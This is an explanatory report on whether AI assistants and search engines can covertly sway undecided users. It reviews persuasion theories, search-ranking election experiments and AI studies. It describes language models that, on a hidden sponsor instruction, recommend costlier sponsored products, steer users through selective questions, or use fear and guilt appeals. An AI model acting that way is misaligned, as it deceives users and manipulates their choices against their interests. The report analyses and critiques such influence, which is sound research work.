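# Covert AI influence on users without prior preferences

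## What it means to arrive undecided, and what makes influence covert

Many people consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT before they buy something, vote or settle on a plan. Some already know what they want, while others have no preference yet, or only a weak one, and hope the assistant will help them find it. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science have asked whether an assistant can sway undecided people more than others without their noticing, and whether assistants in everyday use do so. The idea that undecided people are easier to sway in this way remains a hypothesis, because the evidence is mixed and several direct tests found no extra effect on uninformed or uninterested people.

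Suppose two runners ask the same assistant about a running watch. Ana names the brand she wants. Ben writes only that he has taken up running and needs a watch. The company behind the assistant has a deal with a watchmaker and has told the assistant to favour that maker's models. Neither runner knows this. To promote the sponsor's watch to Ana, the assistant has to bring up a product she did not ask for, whereas with Ben it can put that watch at the top of an ordinary answer.

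Language models will do both. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a similar instruction about airlines. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Every model at least sometimes pitched a sponsored airline to a customer who had asked for a different one. The customers were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether Ana or Ben would accept the recommendation.

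### Four ways of being undecided

A prior preference is a leaning towards one option that a person holds before consulting the assistant. Ben has at most a weak preference about watches, so he is an undecided user on this question. Several states of mind fit that description. Ben may be indifferent, knowing roughly what the watches do and equally content with any of them. He may be uninformed, with no idea what a running watch measures. He may be ambivalent, because he badly wants the long battery life of the bigger watches but dislikes their weight just as much. Or he may lean slightly towards the brand his sister owns, without having thought about it much.

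Undecided people may respond differently to advice depending on why they are undecided. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* (Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which ambivalent people felt uneasy, put off deciding and searched for information one-sidedly, while people with neutral attitudes showed no such unease and tended not to act. An uninformed person depends on whoever supplies the facts, whereas an ambivalent person may already have the facts and need help weighing them.

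Many studies measure opinion on a single scale from negative to positive and treat the middle as "undecided", which groups people who have no opinion with people whose opinion is in the middle. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports on a 2008 British survey in which interviewers asked people about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and asked those who chose the "neither" option why. Only 16%, 13% and 25% of them, respectively, said they held an opinion that was right in the middle. Most had no opinion. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so the share without an opinion would probably be lower for a well-known candidate. Among people without an opinion, those who professed more interest in politics or science tended more often to pick the midpoint instead of admitting that they did not know, which makes it harder to find the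 uninformed by asking them.

People who are torn also choose the midpoint. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, had 45 people, nearly all students, rate robots and staplers on a nine-point scale. The averages were almost identical, 5.9 for robots and 5.8 for staplers. But the same people reported feeling more conflicted about robots (5.7) than about staplers (3.0).

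The usual remedy is to ask for the good side and the bad side separately. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, researchers compute an ambivalence score:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Someone who gives a watch 8 for its good points and 8 for its bad points scores 8, while someone who gives it 2 and 2 scores 2. But a person with a mild leaning, say 5 and 3, also scores 2. The formula therefore identifies ambivalent people, but the researcher has to look at the two ratings to distinguish people with a mild leaning from people with none. Even the ratings can't show whether Ben is indifferent or uninformed, since he might answer 2 and 2 in either case. The researcher also needs to ask him what he knows.

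In *Ambivalence, Information, and Electoral Choice*, Basinger and Lavine (2005) found that voters with ambivalent feelings about the parties typically made up 30% of the electorate in US House of Representatives elections between 1990 and 2000. These voters relied less than others on party identification when they voted. Basinger and Lavine distinguished them from indifferent voters, who had hardly any opinions about the parties, by counting what each respondent liked and disliked about both parties.

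### What makes influence covert

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, call an influence covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. This definition fits a subliminal message well but fits Ben's case less well, because he can see that the assistant is recommending a watch and expects the recommendation to sway him. He cannot see the deal behind the recommendation.

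Philosophers have therefore separated hidden influence from hidden intent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. A study of assistants should cover both. In the sense that matters for Ben, influence is covert when nobody tells the person about its aim or presence and the person usually does not notice it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

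Covert influence is narrower than manipulation in one respect. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious difficulty for defining manipulation as hidden influence. The claims in this report don't depend on how that dispute is settled.

Open persuasion gives the person reasons to assess and does not hide who wants what, and an advertisement can meet that standard. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes advertisements that are labeled "sponsored", kept separate from the answer, and have no effect on what it recommends. If a company does this, Ben can tell which part of the screen somebody paid for. The instruction in his case influences the answer itself, which has no such label.

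An assistant can influence people covertly by lying, but it can also steer them without saying anything false. (Steering means presenting options so that people choose one of them more often, for a reason other than the user's interest.) Suppose the sponsor's watch has the best battery but poor maps. The assistant asks Ben how much battery life matters to him, he truthfully says it matters a good deal, and the assistant recommends that watch. Ben cares even more about maps, but the assistant never asks about them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel (2026)* studies this mechanism in a simulated shop, where the part of the system that makes the final recommendation has no information about who the sponsor is, so the bias comes entirely from the choice of questions. The test involved no human shoppers, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible but doesn't measure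 how much it would affect people's choices.

But an honest assistant would also ask Ben about battery life. Many people who arrive undecided want someone to tell them which features matter and to draw out what they care about. Such help changes what they prefer, and there is nothing wrong with that. It differs from steering in the reason for choosing one question over another, which does not show in the conversation. An outside tester can check for steering by changing which watchmaker is paying while keeping the user and the request the same. If the assistant then asks a different question or makes a different recommendation, the sponsor is influencing its choices.

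Asking users is a weaker method because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes.

### Four claims in one

The suggestion that undecided users are especially open to covert influence contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Each attempt moves undecided users further. This is a claim about susceptibility.
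2. Undecided users meet more attempts. This is a claim about exposure.
3. Undecided users notice fewer of the attempts they meet.
4. Undecided users suffer more harm.

Undecided users could be exposed to more steering than decided users even if they are no more susceptible to it. OpenAI writes that people often use ChatGPT while they are comparing ideas or "working toward a decision". If so, much of any steering would reach people like Ben simply because they are the ones asking. But decided users can be exposed too, as they were when models pitched a sponsored airline to customers who had a different one in mind.

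Counting manipulation attempts is also a poor way to judge how much people's views change. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had one of Google's models argue for or against public policies with volunteers. The model used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. The two sets of instructions did not differ significantly in how often they led the model to change people's views on policy.

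Whether people notice persuasion also needs to be measured separately from what they choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations (2026)* did this in a shopping experiment, recording both whether people chose a sponsored book and whether they detected any persuasion. Ben might notice less than Ana because she asked for one brand and heard about another, whereas he has nothing to compare the answer with. But this is a guess, and Ana might equally skim past the pitch without registering it.

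Harm is the hardest of the four to pin down. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's capacity to reason, from harm in the outcome, which requires that the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest. Judging harm in the outcome requires a baseline, and the sensible one is the watch Ben would have bought if the same assistant had been working without the deal. His earlier self can't be the baseline because he had no preference to depart from. Carroll and colleagues also note that people change their minds without anyone manipulating them, often for the better.

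On that comparison, the users who are easiest to sway are not necessarily the ones harmed most. If Ben is indifferent because the watches are equally good for him and cost the same, the sponsor can win him over with almost no harm to him. Ana may be much harder to sway, but lose far more on the rare occasions when she is swayed. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* also includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best one for the shopper.

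### How an experiment measures influence

Suppose a researcher recruits 400 people who need a running watch. Before they talk to any assistant, she asks what they want, and finds that 200 are undecided and 200 have settled on a brand other than the sponsor's. A random draw then sends half of each group to an assistant with the sponsor's instruction and half to the same assistant without it. The people who get the uninstructed assistant are the control group. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the two halves are alike on average, and a difference in what they buy, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the instruction. These invented figures show the share who choose the sponsor's watch, with two possible results for the decided group:

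| Group | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25% | 45% | 20 percentage points |
| Decided, result A | 5% | 10% | 5 percentage points |
| Decided, result B | 5% | 25% | 20 percentage points |

In the top row, steering raises the share of undecided people who buy the sponsor's watch by 20 points, from the 25% who would have bought it anyway to 45%. This shows that steering affects undecided people's choices, but finding out whether it affects them more than decided people requires comparing the two groups. Under result A, the instruction's effect is 15 points larger for undecided people, while under result B it is the same for both groups, even though far more of the undecided end up with the sponsor's watch. A study that recruits only undecided people cannot distinguish the two results.

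Comparing effects between groups also requires more people than measuring an effect within one group. With a hundred people in each cell, the 20-point effect has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 15-point gap between groups in result A has a margin of about 15, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The choice of measure affects which group appears more influenced. In result A, the undecided move four times as far in percentage points, but the sponsor's share doubles among the decided and rises only 1.8-fold among the undecided.

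In this design, having a preference is a moderator, a trait that may make the treatment's effect larger or smaller. It has to be measured before the treatment, because an assistant that has just talked someone into a watch may also have changed how decided they say they were. The direction of the preference also matters. If the researcher had included people who already wanted the sponsor's watch, perhaps 95% of them would have bought it without any steering, leaving at most 5 percentage points to gain. This ceiling effect can make decided people look resistant to influence when their purchase rate simply had little room to rise.

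Even if the researcher randomly assigns which assistant each runner uses, she cannot randomly assign whether a runner arrives undecided. Undecided runners may also know less about watches or care less about running, so if the instruction affects them more than other runners, any of these differences could be the reason.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, show how much such choices matter. The control group, about a third of the participants, read information cards instead of talking to the model, but the cards were slanted too. The comparison therefore measures what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, and gives little evidence of what slant adds to balanced advice. Everyone first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. The researchers then grouped people who answered exactly 50 with those who already leaned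 the model's way, and recorded whether their belief grew stronger, so the published measures include no separate figure for people who started without a leaning. Separating out the 50s would help, though that group would still mix people who were indifferent, torn, or unwilling to say that they did not know.

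## Theories that predict who is moved most

Most of the relevant theories from psychology, political science and economics imply that indifferent, torn and uninformed people respond differently to influence, so treating them as one group could be misleading. Researchers developed these theories long before AI assistants existed, to explain speeches, gambles, election news and shopping, so applying them to Ben and his running watch takes some guesswork. The theories also differ on how easy he is to sway.

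### Two routes to a change of mind

Around 1980 the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people change their minds by one of two routes, an idea they developed into the elaboration likelihood model ("elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message). On the central route, a person judges the arguments on their quality. On the peripheral route, the person relies on a cue, such as an expert's name or a likeable speaker, without thinking much about the issue. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think about the message. Their motivation depends partly on involvement, which is how much the question matters to them.

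*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who thought they were rating recordings for a campus radio station. They all heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, a proposal the researchers expected them to dislike.

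The researchers varied three things independently, which gave eight groups. To vary involvement, they told half the students that the university might make changes the following year, and the other half that any changes would come in ten years. To vary the cue, they attributed the recording either to a high school class or to a national commission led by a Princeton professor. The arguments were either strong, with statistics on how such exams had reversed a fall in test scores elsewhere, or weak, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and now had a prestigious job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length.

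Here is how far each group agreed with the proposal afterwards, in standard deviations above or below the average of all participants:

| Involvement | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while the expert source raised it by only about 0.1. Among students who would have left long before the exam was introduced, the expert source raised agreement by 0.7 and strong arguments raised it by 0.3.

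These figures don't show that the uninvolved students were easier to persuade. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18, and only two of the eight groups scored significantly higher, both made up of involved students who heard strong arguments. The uninvolved students who heard an expert scored 0.4 to 0.6 above the baseline, a difference the experiment could not distinguish from chance. The baseline is also rough, because the researchers surveyed those 18 students about two years after the others. Low involvement made an expert source more effective and good arguments less effective, so the total effect depended on which of the two a message had.

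An assistant with a poor case for the sponsor's watch should therefore have the most influence on users who don't much mind which watch they get. It could put the watch at the top of a list, or mention that coaches like it, and these users might choose it without looking further. If the watch is good, the assistant should have the most influence on users who care which one they get.

Undecided users may still be highly involved. Ben may care a great deal about spending a week's wages on a running watch, yet be unable to judge the arguments because he doesn't know what the watch measures. We can learn little about this from the exam experiment, because its involved and uninvolved students knew equally much about the subject. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) studied the effect of knowledge in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, using a message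 that went against people's existing opinions. People who could recall relevant information apparently used it to criticise the message, and their opinions hardly changed. Those who could recall little seemed to rely on outside cues and were more likely to be persuaded. The clearest prediction is therefore that uninformed people are easier to win over with such cues. A runner who is torn between two watches but knows both well should be harder to win over this way.

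Other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement. Famous athletes had more influence on students who had little involvement in the product, while the quality of the arguments mattered more to those who were highly involved. Chaiken (1980) found that a likeable speaker persuaded uninvolved people, while six arguments persuaded involved people more than two did. In the exam paper, Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice how many arguments there are without thinking about any of them, so the number may itself be a cue. AI models persuade partly by the quantity of information they supply, so a long list of facts could sway both readers who check each fact and readers who only notice the list's length.

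From a review of earlier studies, Petty and Cacioppo also expected opinions that rest on cues to fade sooner and to predict behaviour less well. The exam experiment couldn't test this because it measured opinions only once, right after the recording. Fading would also do little to protect someone who buys the watch in the same conversation.

Later researchers have kept the model but criticized it as loose. The critical review *The elaboration likelihood model*, written more than three decades after the original, lists main issues including the model's descriptive nature, whether its two routes are ends of a continuum, and whether people can use both at once. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls results on involvement "somewhat unstable" and proposes that having a stake in a topic makes people even-handed only if they know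 little about it. Its two experiments gave this some support. On that view, Ben would fairly judge the arguments he hears, but the assistant would still choose which arguments to show him.

### Preferences that people build while choosing

The elaboration likelihood model describes how a message changes an attitude, but a user without prior preferences may have no attitude to change. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for it.

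One of these studies took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They picked the two about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 88% of the time they put the higher price on the long shot. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the money at stake when they set a price but give more weight to the odds when they choose. It's hard to say which answer reflected the gamblers' real preferences.

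Another experiment comes closer to Ben's situation. Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until they thought the two equally good, for example two baseball players, one with the better batting average and one with more home runs. When they had to choose between the two in a later session, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important feature, rather than picking at random as truly indifferent people might. An assistant that can influence which feature seems important might therefore determine Ben's choice without criticizing the other watch. Asking about battery life and never about maps could be enough, although Slovic's experiments did not test this.

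Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) apply the same idea to shopping in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. They argue that people can process only a limited amount of information, so they often come to a purchase without well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task.

Economists tried hard to discredit the casino result because it contradicts the assumption that people have stable preferences and act on them. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes and still found them. Two teams eliminated the reversals in artificial markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and were harshly penalized for inconsistency. Ben gets hardly any of that training, because he buys a watch only every few years and may never find out what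 the alternative would have been like.

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, including those about jobs, homes, cars and surgery. This is in some tension with the elaboration likelihood model, which implies that people think hardest and rely least on cues when a decision matters to them. But a person can think hard and still construct a preference from whatever came up in the conversation.

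These experiments compared ways of asking and did not sort people by how strong their preferences were beforehand, so they do not test whether people without prior preferences are moved more. It seems reasonable to infer that Ana, who arrives wanting a particular brand, has less of a preference to construct than Ben. Constructed preferences may also not last. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision had returned to their starting level a week later, and even within 15 minutes.

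### Attention and resistance

The political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes a receive-accept-sample model, in which paying attention makes people both easier and harder to influence. People first receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accept or reject it. When asked for their opinion, they sample the considerations that come to mind and answer according to the balance. If three of the four considerations in Ben's head favour a watch, he has a three in four chance of saying he favours it. Zaller therefore treats a change of attitude as a lasting shift in that balance rather than a conversion from one settled opinion to another (1992, *Basic processes of “attitude change”*).

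Attentive people receive more messages. They are also better at rejecting those that clash with their values or their party, because they know enough to see the clash. People resist such arguments, according to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, only "to the extent that they possess the contextual information" to recognise them. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. With invented figures:

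| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Middling | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The moderately attentive move most, because the inattentive miss the message and the attentive reject it. But if the campaign is so intense that everyone receives the message, the last column becomes 80%, 50% and 10%, and the least attentive move most. *Tests of the one-message model* (Zaller, 1992) examines how the pattern changes with the intensity of the message and the familiarity of the issue. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, gives contested House races as an example where the moderately attentive move most and presidential elections as an example where the least attentive do.

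A conversation with an assistant resembles the loud campaign. Ben asked the question, so he will probably read the answer, and his lack of interest in watches no longer keeps persuasive messages from reaching him. Under this model, the least informed users should be the easiest to sway in a conversation, even if moderately informed people were the easiest to sway through the news.

In Zaller's model, people resist a message when they notice that it contradicts something they already believe. Even being well informed gives people no reason to reject a message if they have no relevant predisposition. A footnote in *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) predicts that voters without predispositions will accept the arguments of both sides and end up ambivalent. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) models citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages, as most voters do in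 a contested election. Ambivalence of this kind requires hearing both sides, but Ben hears only one in a private conversation about watches.

Dobrzynska and Blais then tested the model with a survey of 3,609 voters in the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception did rise with awareness. Among the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew, the more aware were no more likely to align their opinion of the agreement with their predispositions. During the campaign, the estimated probability that voters inclined against the agreement would support it fell by 66 percentage points among the least aware and 55 among the most aware. They also object that the model's predictions change with an issue's intensity and familiarity,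 terms vague enough that a defender can usually interpret them to fit the result.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still considered the core of the model sound but thought he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on issues and then give those positions little weight when they vote. A study that records only what people say after talking to an assistant might therefore overestimate the assistant's effect on what they do. Lodge (1995) offered an alternative to the model's sampling step, arguing that voters respond to campaign information they can no longer recall. If that is right, someone can change their mind because of an answer and be unable to say which part persuaded them, even when nobody has hidden anything.

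### Two small models with numbers

The theories so far describe undecided people in words. Two simple formulas show how much the predictions depend on what "undecided" means and how researchers measure the effect.

The Bayesian model treats an opinion as a position plus a weight that reflects how sure the person is. A message has a position and a weight too, and the new opinion is the weighted average:

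new opinion = (prior × prior weight + message × message weight) / (prior weight + message weight)

Suppose Ben rates a watch at 50 out of 100 with a weight of 1, and the assistant's answer counts as a rating of 80 with the same weight. The weighted average moves his rating to 65. If he were a runner who had tried several watches and was torn between their good and bad points, his initial weight might be 9, and his rating would rise only to 53. A survey with a single scale would record him as undecided in both cases, although his rating moves five times as far in the first.

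The distance between a person's starting view and the message's position also matters. Someone who dislikes the watch, starting at 10, and is three times as sure as Ben would move to 27.5 after the same message. That is a change of 17.5 points, compared with Ben's 15. So the model doesn't always predict the largest change among undecided people. They move further than surer people who start from the same place, but they have less room to move than people who start at the opposite end from the message.

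Bartels (1993) used this model in *Messages Received* to study the 1980 American presidential campaign, using interviews with the same 758 people in February, June and September. He concluded that the media are most likely to change opinions when prior opinions are weak, especially about new candidates and issues. The estimated effect of television news on ratings of Ronald Reagan was borderline significant in June and undetectable by September, when opinions of him had become more stable.

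This is weaker support than it looks, because Bartels assumed the averaging rule and did not test it. To make the estimates workable, he also assumed that new information has the same relative weight in everyone's opinion, which would be true if people who already know more also take in more. Under that assumption, the study can't show whether unsure people move further than sure ones.

Error in survey answers can make people's opinions look much more changeable than they are. In the interviews Bartels analyzed, people appeared to have acquired more than 80% of their September information since February. After he corrected for the error, the figure was a little over a third. Zaller and Feldman (1992) similarly report that when interviewers repeated a question after six months, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. An experiment that uses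 a single question to sort people into decided and undecided groups will therefore put some in the wrong group, which tends to hide any difference between the groups.

The weight of a message also depends on what people believe about its source. On a simple average, weak evidence in favour of a watch should never lower Ben's opinion of it if the message lies above his starting point. But weak evidence sometimes backfires. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains this by what listeners expect: if they think a speaker wants to persuade them, they expect the strongest evidence available, and a feeble argument suggests that there is nothing better. A user who takes the assistant for a neutral adviser has no reason to draw that conclusion, which is one way in which hiding the sponsor could help the sponsor. (Researchers call what people know about persuaders' motives and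 tactics persuasion knowledge.)

The logit model is about choices instead of opinions. It belongs to a tradition that *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) contrasts with constructed preferences, in which consumers have well-developed preferences and choose the option with the most attractive mix of features, give or take some randomness. If v is how much more utility a person expects from the sponsor's watch than from its rival, the chance of choosing the sponsor's watch is

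P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

where e is about 2.718. Someone with v = 0 chooses either watch half the time. If steering adds 0.8 to v, that person's chance of choosing the sponsor's watch rises from 50% to 69%. Now take someone who would choose the rival 95% of the time. The same push leaves them choosing the rival 90% of the time. The undecided person has moved by 19 percentage points and the decided one by between 5 and 6.

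In this model, undecided and decided people are equally suggestible. Both received a push of 0.8, which multiplies the odds of choosing the sponsor's watch by 2.2, but the same push changes the probability more when the choice is nearly even. The results of the invented experiment with 400 runners therefore look different when converted into utility. In result A, steering raised the sponsor's share from 25% to 45% among undecided runners and from 5% to 10% among decided ones. Those are pushes of 0.90 and 0.75, so the two groups responded almost equally. In result B, the sponsor's share among decided runners rose from 5% to 25%, a push of 1.85, which is about twice that of the undecided runners.

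Another reasonable measure is the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) use to compare studies in *Persuasion*. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. For result A it is 27% among the undecided and 5% among the decided. The effect on undecided runners is therefore four times the effect on decided runners in percentage points, five times as a persuasion rate and only 1.2 times in utility. A regulator who wants to know how many people bought the wrong watch needs the percentage points, while the utility figure is more useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether undecided people are more susceptible.

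A group's average can also be misleading here. If half the people in a group would choose the sponsor's watch 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the sponsor's share is 50%, the same as if everyone were undecided. But the push of 0.8 would raise the share to only 54%.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories conflict on several points that experiments with search engines and assistants can test:

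1. **Does caring about the decision protect people?** According to the elaboration likelihood model, users with a lot at stake should pay less attention to a cue such as a high position in a list and more to the quality of the arguments. If people construct their preferences, high stakes should protect them less, because important purchases are often unfamiliar ones.
2. **Does knowledge protect people who have no leaning?** Wood and colleagues' results suggest that people use what they know to find fault with a message. In Zaller's model, knowledge helps only if the message contradicts a predisposition, so a well-informed undecided user should accept it about as readily as an uninformed one.
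3. **Do torn and uninformed people differ?** They should in the Bayesian model, if the torn are surer of where they stand. In the logit model, two people who are equally likely to choose the sponsor's watch respond identically to the same push.
4. **Do undecided people move further than firm opponents?** The logit model predicts that they do, in percentage points, although mild opponents, such as people who would choose the sponsor's watch 40% of the time, should move about as far as the undecided. The Bayesian model allows even fairly firm opponents to move further when researchers measure opinions on a scale, since they start further from the message.
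5. **Who moves most when everyone reads the message?** Zaller's model points to the least informed. If people with middling knowledge still moved most in a conversation, missed messages could not be the reason.
6. **How long does the change last?** Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions that rest on cues to fade sooner than those that rest on arguments, and Simon's results suggest that newly built preferences can fade within a week. In the Bayesian model a new opinion stays put until new information arrives, and Zaller also describes attitude change as lasting.

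## Experiments that manipulate search rankings

Researchers began testing whether search engines can sway undecided people several years before ChatGPT appeared. The best-known experiments changed only the order of search results. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a cue such as a high position in a list works best on people who know or care little about the question. The experiments found a large effect on people who had barely heard of the candidates and a small one on voters in a real election. But nearly all the experiments included only undecided people, so they provide little evidence about whether decided people would have moved less.

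### Five experiments on undecided voters

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. They called the result the search engine manipulation effect. *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein's written testimony to the US Senate, reprints the whole paper.

The experiments used a mock search engine, Kadoodle, that looked much like Google. Participants read short biographies of two candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to look through 30 real web pages, listed six at a time, before rating the candidates and voting again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top and pages favouring the opponent at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw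 a list that favoured neither.

The first four experiments used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have a view on it. Three took place in San Diego with 102 people each, who rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10 on average. The fourth had 2,100 participants, recruited online from all 50 states. For the fifth, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election who had not yet voted and described themselves as undecided. They were split into three groups, and each group saw search results that favoured a different candidate (Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi), so there was no control group.

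In the second experiment, Epstein and Robertson tried to hide the bias on the first screen of results by moving one page that favoured the opponent up to fourth place. In the third and fourth experiments, they put the opposing page in third place, where more people would see it.

| Experiment | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
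|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no disguise | 31 → 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
| 2. San Diego, opposing page fourth | 30 → 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| 3. San Diego, opposing page third | 30 → 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
| 4. US, online, opposing page third | 701 → 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 | 8.6% |
| 5. India, real election | 728 → 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 | 0.5% |

The first three experiments were too small to show whether the disguise weakened the effect, because their margins of error overlap, but the disguise made the bias harder to notice in San Diego. Epstein and Robertson counted people as having noticed only if they said something about the rankings had "bothered" them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted" to explain why. The researchers never asked about bias directly, to avoid prompting people, and they accept that they probably missed some who noticed.

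### What a 37% shift means

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is vote manipulation power, or VMP. If x people in the biased groups support the favoured candidate before the search and x′ support that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

VMP measures the relative rise in supporters, so it is larger than the change in vote share. If 50 people out of 100 support a candidate before the search and 65 do afterwards, VMP is 30%, but the candidate has gained only 15 percentage points. In a two-way race where about half the participants initially support the favoured candidate, VMP is about twice the rise in points. With three candidates it is about three times the rise, so India's 10.6% amounts to fewer than 4 points.

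Like any relative measure, VMP also makes the same gain look larger when a candidate starts with few supporters. In *Watching the watchers*, a critique of the 2015 paper, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig gives a three-candidate example in which VMP reaches 110%. VMP therefore can't be the share of voters who changed their minds, though people often describe it that way.

The effect in the fourth experiment was still large in percentage points. After the search, 54% of the control group chose Gillard, compared with 70% of those whose list favoured her and 33% of those whose list favoured Abbott. Reordering the same 30 pages therefore gave Gillard 16 more points or Abbott 21 more, after about five minutes of searching.

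Zweig calculates that each candidate in India gained between 2 and 4 points. The 2015 paper also gives a higher VMP for India, 19.8%, which Epstein and Robertson calculated by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company could predict who would react this way and show those people different results. But they identified these people only by how they voted after the search, and leaving out everyone who moved away from the favoured candidate will increase almost any estimate. Zweig traces the paper's headline claim of "20% or more" to the 19.8% figure.

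### From a search page to an election

Epstein and Robertson went on to estimate how close an election would have to be for biased rankings to decide it. For two candidates their formula is

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online, u is the share of those who are undecided, and W is the largest winning margin that the rankings could control. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 2%.

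For example, in an electorate of 1,000 voters who would otherwise split evenly, 800 are online and 80 of those are undecided. Epstein and Robertson assume that half of the undecided, 40 people, would vote for the favoured candidate anyway. A 25% rise adds 10 more, all taken from the opponent. The result becomes 510 to 490, a margin of 20, or 2%.

Zweig objects that VMP adds up the effects of lists that favour opposing candidates, whereas anyone rigging an election would favour only one. This is a fair objection to the paper's wording, which at this point calls VMP the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. But adding the two effects still gives the right answer on average, because each vote that changes sides alters the margin by two. The three-candidate version of the formula does contain a mistake. Epstein and Robertson assume an even three-way split but still give the favoured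 candidate half of the undecided voters at the start. If the candidate starts with a third instead, the controllable margin falls to 50% of the two-candidate figure, not the 75% they state.

The formula assumes that every undecided voter who is online researches the candidates on the biased search engine, and that any change in their preference lasts until they vote. If VMP is 10.6%, as in India, the 2% margin in the example shrinks to about 0.8%, even without the correction for three candidates. The experiments measured votes only minutes after the search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary. They expect repeated searches to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, presents evidence that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger shifts, but voters in a real campaign also hear from the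 other side.

Epstein's public claims went much further than the experiments. In August 2015, Fortune covered the work under the headline *Researchers claim that Google could ‘rig the 2016 election’* (Addady, 2015). A year later, Epstein (2016) wrote in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* that Google "has already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. In an undated version of the text on ProMarket, the wording is "has likely been determining".

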